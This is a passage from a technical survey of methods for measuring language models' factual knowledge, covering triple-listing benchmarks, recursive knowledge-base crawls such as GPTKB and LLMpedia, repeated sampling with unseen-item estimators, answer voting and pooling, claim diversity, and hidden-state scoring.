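| GPT-5.4 | Low | 21.5 | 83.5 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 20.9 | 84.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 22.9 | 85.1 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 10.5 | 92.2 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 13.0 | 87.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 14.6 | 88.6 | 24.5 |

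Completeness varied by less than 3 points across effort levels for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could be due to chance, given that each figure is based on 1,000 judgments. It varied much more for Claude Opus 4.6. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that higher effort mainly made this model more likely to assert things, since it left 90 of the 500 subjects blank at low effort and 15 at high effort.

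But the blank lists account for only part of the increase. If Opus covered those 75 additional subjects as fully as the rest, they would contribute about 5 of the 13 points, so most of the increase must come from longer lists for subjects it already described.

Most of the additional statements also seem to be correct. Multiplying list length by precision gives about 9.4 supported triples per subject at low effort and 17.9 at high effort, so roughly 8.5 of the 12.3 extra triples, or about 70%, had support. The model could hardly have guessed so many specific facts, so its weights must have held most of them or something close to them. These numbers don't show whether reasoning helped the model recall these facts or only made it less likely to withhold them.

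The BeQu results also allow a rough comparison between reasoning and no reasoning, although Giordano and Razniewski didn't design the experiments for this. In their test of list length, which they ran with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 had 71.0% precision and 25.9% completeness with the standard prompt. In the main test, at medium reasoning effort, it had 84.4% and 26.4%. The share of contradicted statements was 11.4% without reasoning and 6.7% with it. So reasoning seems to have removed many bad statements without bringing out noticeably more of the reference facts. Once the model was reasoning at all, more effort made little difference, much as Zhao and colleagues found for short questions.

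### Subjects that do not exist

The right answer for each of the 100 invented subjects in BeQu is an empty list. The table compares three models' answers for these subjects with the length of their lists for real subjects.

| Model | Invented subjects described | Triples written | Triples per described subject | Triples per real subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | 10 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | 45 | 37 |
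| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | 7 | 6 |

When DeepSeek and Llama described an invented subject, they wrote at least as much as they did about an average real one. A long list from either model is therefore not evidence that it knows the subject. GPT-5.4 wrote less about invented subjects and usually declined to describe them.

Llama 4 Scout was more likely to describe an invented subject than a real one. In the main test, its answers covered at most 341 of the 500 real subjects on average. The invented names may have made answering easier because many of them describe what they refer to, such as "Mediterranean Logistics Coordination Agency", whereas the name of an obscure real person or village gives a model much less information.

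The count slightly overstates the problem, because it includes sensible inferences from a name, such as that Apple makes the "iPhone 19 Pro". But a list of 45 triples must include many claims that can't be inferred this way.

### How a recursive crawl works

BeQu still needs someone to choose the subjects. A recursive crawl starts with one subject and takes the rest from the model's own answers. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, carried out the first very large one, GPTKB, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

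1. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about a starting subject. They chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who envisioned linked documents in 1945.
2. Collect the objects of the resulting triples, such as MIT and Everett, Massachusetts.
3. Ask the model which of these are named things and which are dates, descriptions or other phrases. Keep only the named things.
4. Put each new name in a queue and ask for all the facts about it.
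5. Repeat, finishing one layer of subjects before starting the next.
6. Merge relations and categories that mean the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and merge duplicate people.

Step 3 keeps the crawl on topic. Early attempts had drifted into translations and other facts about language. The crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten layers, when they had queried the model about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them. The crawl produced 101 million triples and cost $3,500.

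To estimate precision, another model compared each of 1,000 sampled triples with five web search results. It judged 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false, so the search results settled fewer than half of the cases. Larger models did better. In a smaller crawl, 78% of GPT-4o's triples were confirmed, compared with 38% of GPT-4o-mini's.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*, spending $14,000 and again collecting about 100 million triples. Ghosh and colleagues audited this version and found that 75% of the sampled triples were true. They contrast this with GPT-4.1's 90.2% score on MMLU, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can recognize or guess the answer, and the crawl covers much more obscure subjects.

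Some errors come from the cleanup rather than the model. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples they couldn't verify. The object was wrong in 32, and the subject was ambiguous, obscure or nonexistent in 9. The other 9 had dubious relations, probably because the merging step had combined relations with different meanings. At least 2% of the subjects were also duplicates under another name. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) merge duplicates during the crawl, and have collected 38.4 million triples about more than a million subjects. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski's *GPTKB Studio* (2026) lets users run such crawls in a browser on a topic of their choice.

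Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether gaps in the crawl were facts that the model knew but had left out. If A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse, but GPTKB v1.5 contained both statements for only 16% of spouse triples. They asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing reverse statements. It gave the expected name for 9, gave nothing for 13, and hallucinated for the rest.

Asking again recovered few of the missing statements. This fits the reversal curse, since the model may have stored each fact mainly in one direction. But some of the original statements may have been false, leaving no correct reverse statement to recall.

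### Crawls that end and crawls that don't

If a model holds a finite number of facts and declines to answer when it knows nothing about a subject, a crawl should eventually run out of new subjects. Neither of the large crawls got that far, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls, each restricted to one topic: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* or the German stock index DAX 40. They told the model to return an empty list for anything off-topic.

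| Model | Topic | Runs that ended | Average entities | Average triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Babylon | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | *The Big Bang Theory* | 10 of 10 | 163 | 1,137 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DAX 40 | 10 of 10 | 274 | 1,656 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Babylon | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Babylon | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Babylon | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
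| Llama 4 Scout | Babylon | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |

The GPT-4.1-mini crawls took two to three hours each. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout were still adding entities after 96 hours, when Giordano and Razniewski stopped them. Their entities included made-up Wikidata identifiers such as "Q768509", phrases such as "section of Babylon", and subjects unrelated to ancient Babylon, such as Iraq's central bank. A smaller model, Teuken 7B, got stuck repeating a syllable at the end of a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity.

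Even GPT-4.1-mini, which finished in English and six other languages, failed to finish when the prompts were in Italian, German or French. It kept adding slight variations on names it had already used, such as the government of Elam and then the government of Elam during the Babylonian period. Whether a model finishes therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

These crawls don't show that reasoning makes a crawl run longer. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were both trained to reason, but gpt-oss-120b finished within about an hour.

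### When a crawl stops measuring memory

A crawl magnifies mistakes because a false object can become the next subject. Suppose each invented subject leads, on average, to r further invented subjects. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r < 1

One invented subject leads to an expected total of two if r is 0.5, and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Abstention keeps r low because an empty list adds nothing to the queue. Llama 4 Scout described 91 of the 100 invented subjects in BeQu, so it isn't surprising that its crawl never ended.

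A crawl that ends may still contain many false statements, and Giordano and Razniewski didn't test the accuracy of their small crawls. Other evidence can help distinguish recalled statements from invented ones.

Output that follows the prompt more closely than the subject is a warning sign. GPT-4o-mini's prompt mentioned the numbers 10 and 50, and the model wrote 10 triples each for 860,000 subjects and 50 each for 66,000. Most of its other lists were close to one of these lengths. It seems unlikely that the model had exactly ten facts to give about so many subjects, so it probably left out some facts and invented others to match the suggested lengths.

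Names in a series are another sign of made-up subjects, as when GPT-4o-mini invented characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72" by changing the number. The share of its subjects whose existence a web search could confirm also fell with depth, to about 70% by the tenth layer. In GPTKB v1.5, however, the accuracy of the sampled triples stayed about the same from layer to layer, even though the share of subjects listed in Wikidata fell.

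Repeating a crawl is a further test, because a model should repeat facts it has stored more often than arbitrary inventions. For repeated Babylon crawls, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entities that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either run. The average was 0.33. For two runs of equal size, this means about half of each run's entities also appeared in the other. The figure was 0.41 for *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for DAX 40.

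These runs differed even though they used a temperature of 0. For Hammurabi, they gave between 14 and 40 triples. Commercial models can vary slightly at that setting, and a crawl magnifies small differences because a run that leaves out a subject may never reach the subjects beyond it. Raising the temperature to 1 or starting from another Babylonian subject hardly changed the overlap.

Well-known entities reappeared more often. For Babylon, the overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements and 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata. This suggests that repeated items are more reliable, but it doesn't prove that the others are false. A model may produce an obscure fact in only some runs and repeat a popular mistake in all of them. Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping items that appear in several runs, which gives a more stable collection but removes some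 rarely stated facts.

Hu and colleagues describe a crawl as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because better prompts might bring out more. That is reasonable for the correct statements, but not for the full count of 101 million triples, which includes false and duplicate ones. Repeated answers can support statistical estimates of how much of a model's knowledge hasn't been elicited.

### LLMpedia: an encyclopedia from memory

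In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write whole articles instead of triples. The model first proposes six or seven headings for a subject, then writes the article and marks names that could have their own articles. The software removes duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", and adds the remaining names to the queue. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, again starting from Vannevar Bush. Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek V3 model wrote about 120,000 each. With further articles on selected topics, the total is about 1.3 million.

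Saeed and Razniewski checked a sample of the articles by having GPT-4.1-nano extract up to ten claims from each, compare them with Wikipedia, and label each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. They searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so the generated article couldn't influence which evidence they found. The table gives results for GPT-5-mini by the number of links from the starting subject.

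| Links from the start | Subjects found in Wikipedia (%) | Supported (%) | Refuted (%) | Unverifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 92 | 84.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 67 | 72.6 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 51 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample of 1,000 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

The last three columns cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article. For the 433 subjects in the random sample without one, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites and other sites with trusted domain endings such as .gov. They found usable evidence for 311 subjects. This evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and was inconclusive for 41.8%.

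They also report a "precision" of 97.1% for the random sample, but this excludes unverifiable claims. By BeQu's definition, the precision is 68.4%.

### Why unverifiable claims count as neither knowledge nor error

The judge may label a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it. Suppose an article says a school was founded in 1920. The claim is refuted if Wikipedia gives 1850, but unverifiable if Wikipedia mentions only where the school is and what it teaches, whether the model recalled the year or made it up.

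The rule is sensible, because reference works leave out many true facts. But it also means that invented details are unlikely to be refuted if no source discusses them. If the judge's labels are right, the true share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to 31.7%.

Saeed and Razniewski infer from the steady refuted share that GPT-5-mini doesn't make more false claims as it moves away from the starting subject, but the data don't establish this, because obscure subjects tend to have less written about them that could contradict a false claim. The rate of invented claims could rise considerably while the refuted share stayed at 1%. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) are more cautious in *LLMPEDIA*, a later description of the project's website, where they say that unverifiable claims may be either obscure knowledge or plausible hallucinations.

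More evidence can settle some of these claims. For GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims and neither supported nor contradicted six others. Evidence from the web then supported five of those six. Claims that can't be verified from Wikipedia can therefore be true, but one article isn't enough to estimate how often they are.

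These figures mostly leave out subjects that don't exist, because Saeed and Razniewski exclude subjects that have no Wikipedia article and for which the web search finds nothing usable. They excluded 122 of the 1,000 sampled subjects this way. Some of these are probably real but obscure. Others may be invented, and their articles would consist largely of false claims.

### Different subjects from different models

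Saeed and Razniewski also compared each model's first 120,000 articles. Only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three collections, or about 17% of each model's list. They conclude that the models' knowledge differs considerably.

Some of this difference would arise even if one model ran the crawl three times. In the Babylon crawls, three runs of GPT-4.1-mini shared 560 to 690 entities. This count and the overlap between pairs of runs imply that roughly a fifth of all the entities appeared in all three. A figure like that is a better baseline for the 7.3% than 100% is, although the Babylon crawls covered a single topic and ran to the end. The LLMpedia comparison stops at 120,000 articles, so a model may know many subjects that it hadn't reached. Asking each model about the others' subjects would test this directly.

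Asking a model to write from a political viewpoint can also bring out different material without making its checkable claims much less accurate. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about selected topics as a neutral, left-leaning or conservative author. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning version used words such as "exploitation" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per 1,000 tokens than the conservative one. Among claims the evidence could settle, the share that was supported differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas.

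### Fact sheets, confidence labels and reasoning

Before the main crawl, Saeed and Razniewski tested three additions to the article prompt with GPT-5-mini: having the model write a fact sheet about the subject before the article, having it attach a confidence between 0.75 and 1 to each linked name, and raising its reasoning effort from minimal to low. They generated 5,000 articles with each of the eight combinations and checked 500 of them.

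| Fact sheet | Confidence labels | Reasoning | Supported (%) | Refuted (%) | Unverifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Minimal | 89.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| No | No | Low | 84.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| No | Yes | Minimal | 89.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| No | Yes | Low | 85.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Yes | No | Minimal | 93.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Yes | No | Low | 89.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Yes | Yes | Minimal | 93.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
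| Yes | Yes | Low | 92.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Fact sheets raised the supported share by 3.5 to 6.8 percentage points. Yu and colleagues similarly found that models answered better after writing down relevant facts. But fact sheets also increased the cost by about a third, so Saeed and Razniewski left them out of the main crawl. GPT-5-mini could therefore probably exceed the 68.4% supported share measured in that crawl.

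The confidence labels made little difference. They apply to linked names, not individual claims, so they mainly affect which subjects the model writes about next.

More reasoning lowered the supported share in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 4.9 points. Without fact sheets or labels, the refuted share nearly doubled, from 4.5% to 8.2%. Saeed and Razniewski say this happens because longer reasoning adds speculative detail. It may also have added more true details, but the test couldn't detect this because it didn't measure completeness or how specific the claims were. The eight crawls may also have reached different subjects, so some of the differences could come from the subjects rather than the prompts.

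This result seems to conflict with BeQu, where GPT-5.4's precision was 13 points higher with reasoning than without it. The models, effort levels and tasks all differ. A model writing a list of triples can leave out anything that seems doubtful after reasoning, and may return an empty list. In LLMpedia, the model has already proposed six or seven headings and must write something under each, so more reasoning may add material without leading the model to leave anything out.

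## Repeated sampling and the diversity of what comes out

Repeated crawls of the same topic shared only about half of their entities, so a single run shows only part of what a model can output, and so does a single answer. Two models may both give "Paris" as their greedy answer, even if one produces it in 19 of 20 samples and the other in only 7. The second model often produces other answers, and one of them may be right.

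### Wording, claims and valid items

Suppose a model gives these answers to three requests: "The tenth king of Nepal was Birendra", "Birendra was Nepal's tenth king" and "The tenth king of Nepal was Jitari Malla". These are three wordings of two claims, only one of which is correct. Researchers have measured the diversity of wordings, of claims and of correct claims, and the results can differ greatly.

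Counting distinct claims without checking whether they are true makes a model that invents answers look more diverse. If one model names 40 real prize winners over many requests, and another names the same 40 plus 200 people it made up, the second scores six times as high, though a reader learns nothing more from it. Checking items against a reference avoids this, but it also excludes true items that the reference lacks.

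### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. Their procedure, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask a model the same question many times, for example to name 20 theorems.
2. Look up every item in an outside source and discard those that aren't there.
3. Merge different names for the same item, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
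4. Count how many items appeared exactly once (n₁), exactly twice (n₂), and so on.
5. From these counts, estimate how many new items would appear in t times as many further answers.

The last step relies on rare items. If many items appeared only once, there are probably many others that just missed appearing. To make this precise, suppose an item turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, at random. The chance that it is missing from the first sample but appears in the further answers is e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−λt)). Expanding the second factor and adding up over all items gives

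U(t) = t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

if the counts are close to their expected values. For t above 1, the powers of t grow so fast that small accidents in the counts swamp the result. The smoothed Good–Turing estimator therefore uses only the first k counts and shrinks their weights:

U(t) = Σ hₛ·nₛ for s = 1 to k, with hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(B ≥ s)

Here B is the number of successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1).

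For example, suppose 40 items appeared once and 20 appeared twice, and we want to estimate how many new items a second sample of the same size (t = 1) would contain. With k = 2, B is the number of heads in two coin tosses, so P(B ≥ 1) is 0.75 and P(B ≥ 2) is 0.25. The weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the estimate is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 new items.

### Counting theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues prompted nine models at a temperature of 1, asking 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and the diseases against a medical catalog with 11,872 entries. The estimated totals are the number of items seen plus the number of unseen items that KnowSum predicts would appear in 100 times as many answers (t = 100).

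| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
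| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

All nine models are long superseded, so the table is useful only for judging the method. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total, which fits its larger training set. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o should know more theorems than a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but its estimated total is lower.

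The long extrapolation is a weak point. When Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest, their predictions for theorems were close, but the check only reached t = 3. At t = 100 with k = 8, the weights for items seen once, twice and three times are about 7.7, −26 and 52. One item appearing three times instead of twice raises the estimate by about 79, nearly as much as the whole unseen total estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (81 theorems).

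Some of the estimates also contradict each other. For Mistral 7B, the method estimates 1,723 diseases that affect a particular part of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3, it estimates 241 theorems but only 203 items in a broader category that includes theorems, lemmas and laws.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates stop growing at around t = 80, but this plateau doesn't show that the models had run out of items. For any fixed k, the weights approach fixed values as t grows (8, −28, 56 and so on for k = 8), so the estimate levels off whatever the data.

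### Stored knowledge or the reach of one prompt

Li and colleagues interpret the totals as estimates of the knowledge encoded in each model, which would mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew 201 theorems and Llama 3 70B knew 1,706. Claude's total is lower than that of the smallest Llama model in the table, probably because Claude gave nearly the same list every time, not because it knew fewer theorems. The 30,000 requests left room for 600,000 theorem names, but Claude gave only 120 different valid ones.

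The method can predict only what the same prompt would eventually produce. If that prompt makes Claude list the famous theorems every time, the others never appear, so the counts give no evidence of them. A better test of what Claude knew would be to ask it to state some of the theorems that only Llama had named.

Two other results support this reading. Clearer instructions, requests for longer lists and a higher temperature all raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, although none of them changes the model's weights. And when asked to name a possible use for language models, Claude gave 696 different answers in 1,000 replies, more than any other model, so the range of its answers depended heavily on the question.

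Training a text predictor to be an assistant may be one cause of narrow answers. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared base models, which only continue text, with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. They asked for the areas of 100 places and sampled 8 to 12 answers for each. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the most frequent answer was right for 88 places, and at least one sample was right for 95. For the chat version, these figures were 59 and 69. Giving the chat version the base model's text-completion prompt didn't help.

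Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts, but their samples are too small to show this. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from 12 samples more than half the time, so the facts may only have become rare in the output. The effect also depends on the training. For two other pairs of models, the share of places with at least one right answer fell by only 3 and 5 points.

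### Voting on repeated answers

A user with many answers can combine them by voting, which keeps what the model outputs often, or by pooling, which keeps everything. For lists, the two methods differ only in how many answers must include an item for it to be kept. *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models* (Albert-Roulhac, 2026) gives an example in which a model lists the land neighbors of the United States four times: Canada and Mexico; Mexico; Canada; Canada and Panama. Keeping every name wrongly includes Panama. Keeping names that appear in at least half of the answers gives the right list, and requiring more than half leaves only Canada.

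The annual LM-KBC contest allows a fairly clean comparison of such methods. Systems receive a subject and a relation, such as an award and "won by", and must return all the correct objects. Under the 2025 rules, set out in *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), every team had to use the same model, Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning or outside text. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 477 test subjects and six relations.

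Albert-Roulhac's system, ReWiSe, won with an average F-score of 44.4%, compared with 21.2% for the organizers' baseline. It samples 20 reasoned answers and keeps the names that recur often enough, with a separate threshold for each relation. The table compares one answer with 20 combined answers on the validation set.

| Relation | Share of answers required | Precision (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
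| Land borders of a country | 50% | 86.8 → 91.9 | 91.8 → 92.6 |
| Stock exchanges of a company | 35% | 75.5 → 78.0 | 53.3 → 67.3 |
| Winners of an award | 10% | 34.5 → 18.2 | 1.0 → 5.5 |

For borders and stock exchanges, combining answers removed errors and filled gaps. For awards, a name had to appear in only two of the 20 answers, which is close to pooling, and precision fell by about half. Albert-Roulhac chose the thresholds on the same validation subjects used for scoring, so the scores may be slightly too high, but ReWiSe's average was just as good on the hidden test set.

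Higher scores in this contest don't always mean better recall, because the rules give full credit for an empty list when there is no answer. When asked where a person died, ReWiSe had an F-score of 56% and the baseline had 8%. The published averages imply that 57 of the 100 people had no recorded city of death. The baseline named a city for everyone and got 8 right. ReWiSe got 7 right and correctly left 49 blank, so the whole improvement came from abstention.

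Voting also doesn't distinguish a recalled answer from a common guess. Asked where Nicolae Martinescu died, Qwen3-8B answered Bucharest in 6 of 20 samples, gave no city in 5, answered Paris in 4 and named five other places once each. Bucharest, the correct answer, won the vote. But one reasoning trace described him as a historian active in the 20th century and another as a writer who died in 1874. The model apparently couldn't identify him, and may have answered Bucharest only because he was Romanian.

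The opposite failure is a wrong answer that the model repeats consistently. *REAP* (2026), an entry in that year's contest, dropped voting for this reason and because of its cost. The contest rules allowed any open models with up to 32 billion weights in total (AKBC, 2026). Khalil and Mourad used voting, with 64 to 256 samples per question, and finished third. To catch consistent errors on places of death, they first asked the model whether the person was alive, and returned an empty list if all 16 sampled answers were yes. This raised their score on those questions by 3 points.

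### Pooling answers to narrower questions

A model asked for all winners of a prize tends to repeat the same famous ones, so long lists need a different approach. In *Combining Self-Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Divide-and-Conquer*, He and Razniewski (2025) split each award question into 22 requests, most about one decade or one nationality. They then pooled the names and removed duplicates and strings that didn't look like names.

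On the ten test awards, pooling answers from repeated requests raised completeness from the baseline's 9.0% to 20.5% but lowered precision from 24.0% to 16.4%. It used about 26 times as many tokens as the paper's usual method, which has the model describe the subject before it answers. On short lists, pooling lowered the F-score from 86% to 62% for land borders and from 51% to 13% for stock exchanges, because each additional request added new errors but found few of the answers that were still missing.

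In their analysis of the Max Planck Medal, a physics prize, between half and all of the names the model gave for each decade before 1990 belonged to real winners, though often from a different decade. For 1990 onward, it still named well-known physicists, but none had won the medal. Questions about periods the model knew nothing about therefore added only false entries.

Albert-Roulhac tried a more general version in which the model writes ten narrower questions itself. The model answers each one 20 times, and the system keeps names that appear at least twice for any question. Compared with asking the original question 20 times, this raised completeness on awards from 5.5% to 11.8% but lowered precision from 18.2% to 14.1%. It took ten times as many answers, but more samples of the original question hadn't improved the score, so the variety of questions probably mattered more than the number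 of answers.

Narrower questions can also miss names that the broad question produces. Qwen3-8B included Gerty Cori all five times it was asked who had won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, but never when it was asked for the women who had won it.

### Filtering the pool by self-review

A model can also check pooled answers itself, which is a form of reflection. *Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha) compared ways to filter the same candidate answers on 100 training examples. In one, Qwen3-8B scored each answer from 0 to 100 three times, and the filter kept answers that averaged at least 50. Precision rose from 10.1% to 43.8%, while completeness fell only from 31.0% to 30.5%. Keeping answers that appeared at least twice raised precision only to 14.7%.

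The figures make self-review look somewhat better than it is, because the contest's scoring gives an empty list 100% precision. Clay and colleagues' final system, which combined several filters, had 98% precision and 3% completeness on areas in the hidden test, so it must have returned nothing for about 95 of the 100 places.

Khalil and Mourad got better results by using the check more selectively. They accepted award winners that appeared often in the samples and had the model check only the rarer names. They kept a rare name if it appeared at least twice in 64 samples and received a "yes" in at least six of eight checks. This raised their F-score on awards by 2.7 points. Pooling the samples supplied candidates that a vote would have dropped, and the check removed some of the false ones.

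### Diversity of claims in prose

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured what they call epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a model's answers. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, using 200 prompts such as "write me an essay about" the topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the diversity is

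D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four claims are equally common, D = 4. If one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, D is about 2.6, because a reader would mostly encounter the same claim.

Samples of equal size would put a diverse model at a disadvantage, since more of its rare claims would still be missing. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate coverage, the chance that the next claim belongs to a group already seen:

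V = 1 − (n₁/n) · (n − 1)n₁ / ((n − 1)n₁ + 2n₂)

They then cut the models' samples for a topic to the same coverage. The coverage formula uses the same counts as KnowSum. With 40 groups seen once and 20 seen twice among 1,000 claims, V is about 96%. So dozens of items may remain unseen even when nearly every new answer is a repeat.

Diversity rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen. This is some evidence against "knowledge collapse", the worry that people's access to knowledge will narrow as models repeat a few common views. But every model's output was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. Supplying web text to the models increased diversity. Larger models produced less diverse output than smaller ones. On topics tied to a particular country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

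This measure counts both true and false claims. Smaller models usually hallucinate more, so their greater diversity may partly come from made-up claims. The grouping also counts some reworded claims as new. In a check, it had left out about 14% of the claims that belonged in an existing group.

Different models also tend to lead with the same answers, a pattern some researchers call an "artificial hivemind". In the KnowSum experiment, the Pythagorean theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems dominated the lists of theorems, and Alzheimer's disease, asthma and Parkinson's disease dominated the lists of diseases. Rarer items can still differ considerably between models, as the small overlap between the subjects in LLMpedia's three encyclopedias suggests.

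Verbalized sampling aims to elicit answers other than these favorites with a single prompt. The user asks for several answers and a probability for each, so the model has to list less typical answers alongside the obvious one. The stated probabilities may be unreliable, since Hu and Levy found that models' answers about how likely a word is can differ from the probability they assign to it. A longer list of facts may also contain more errors, as it did when Giordano and Razniewski asked DeepSeek for more triples.

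### Accuracy and diversity side by side

The table summarizes the main effects. Precision and completeness describe a method's final list, while the last column describes variety across repeated requests. A dash means there is no figure to report.

| Change | Source | Precision (%) | Completeness (%) | Variety over repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before a single answer | Albert-Roulhac | 52.0 → 58.5 | 39.5 → 42.2 | – |
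| Combining 20 reasoned answers | Albert-Roulhac | 58.5 → 54.3 | 42.2 → 45.4 | – |
| Pooling narrower questions (awards only) | Albert-Roulhac | 18.2 → 14.1 | 5.5 → 11.8 | – |
| Filtering by self-review | Clay and colleagues | 10.1 → 43.8 | 31.0 → 30.5 | – |
| Higher temperature | Li and colleagues | – | – | More valid theorems |
| Larger model | Wright and colleagues | – | – | Fewer distinct claims |
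| Supplied web text | Wright and colleagues | – | – | More distinct claims |

No row has figures for both accuracy and variety, so the table can't show whether reasoning or reflection narrows the range of true claims. Reasoning made answers more consistent on WikiProfile, but consistency is desirable there because each question has one right answer. For awards, 20 combined answers covered 6.9% of the winners without reasoning and 5.5% with it, while the narrower questions covered 10.0% without reasoning and 11.8% with it. With only ten awards, these differences could easily be due to chance. The prompts also differed, because the examples for the original question showed full lists of winners without reasoning and much shorter lists with it.

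A direct test would give one model the same open-ended requests many times under each strategy, check every claim, and count the distinct true ones at equal coverage. It would also need to give each strategy the same number of tokens, since direct prompting can produce many answers with the tokens used by one long reasoning trace.

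## Evidence from hidden states and from retraining

Repeated sampling only finds answers that a model gives at least occasionally in response to a prompt. To look for facts that sampling misses, researchers have examined a model's internal activity while it processes a possible answer, or trained the model further and checked whether it began to give correct answers it hadn't given before.

### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

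In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a way that doesn't depend on any single output. Take a question q, a set A of correct answers in different wordings, and a set B of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method S gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the method ranks correctly:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| · |B|)

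Here a is a correct answer and b is a wrong one. K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

They computed K with three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model picks "correct" when asked to judge the answer. The internal score comes from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If the internal score ranks answers better than all three external scores, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

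One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B, except the length-adjusted ones.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
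| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
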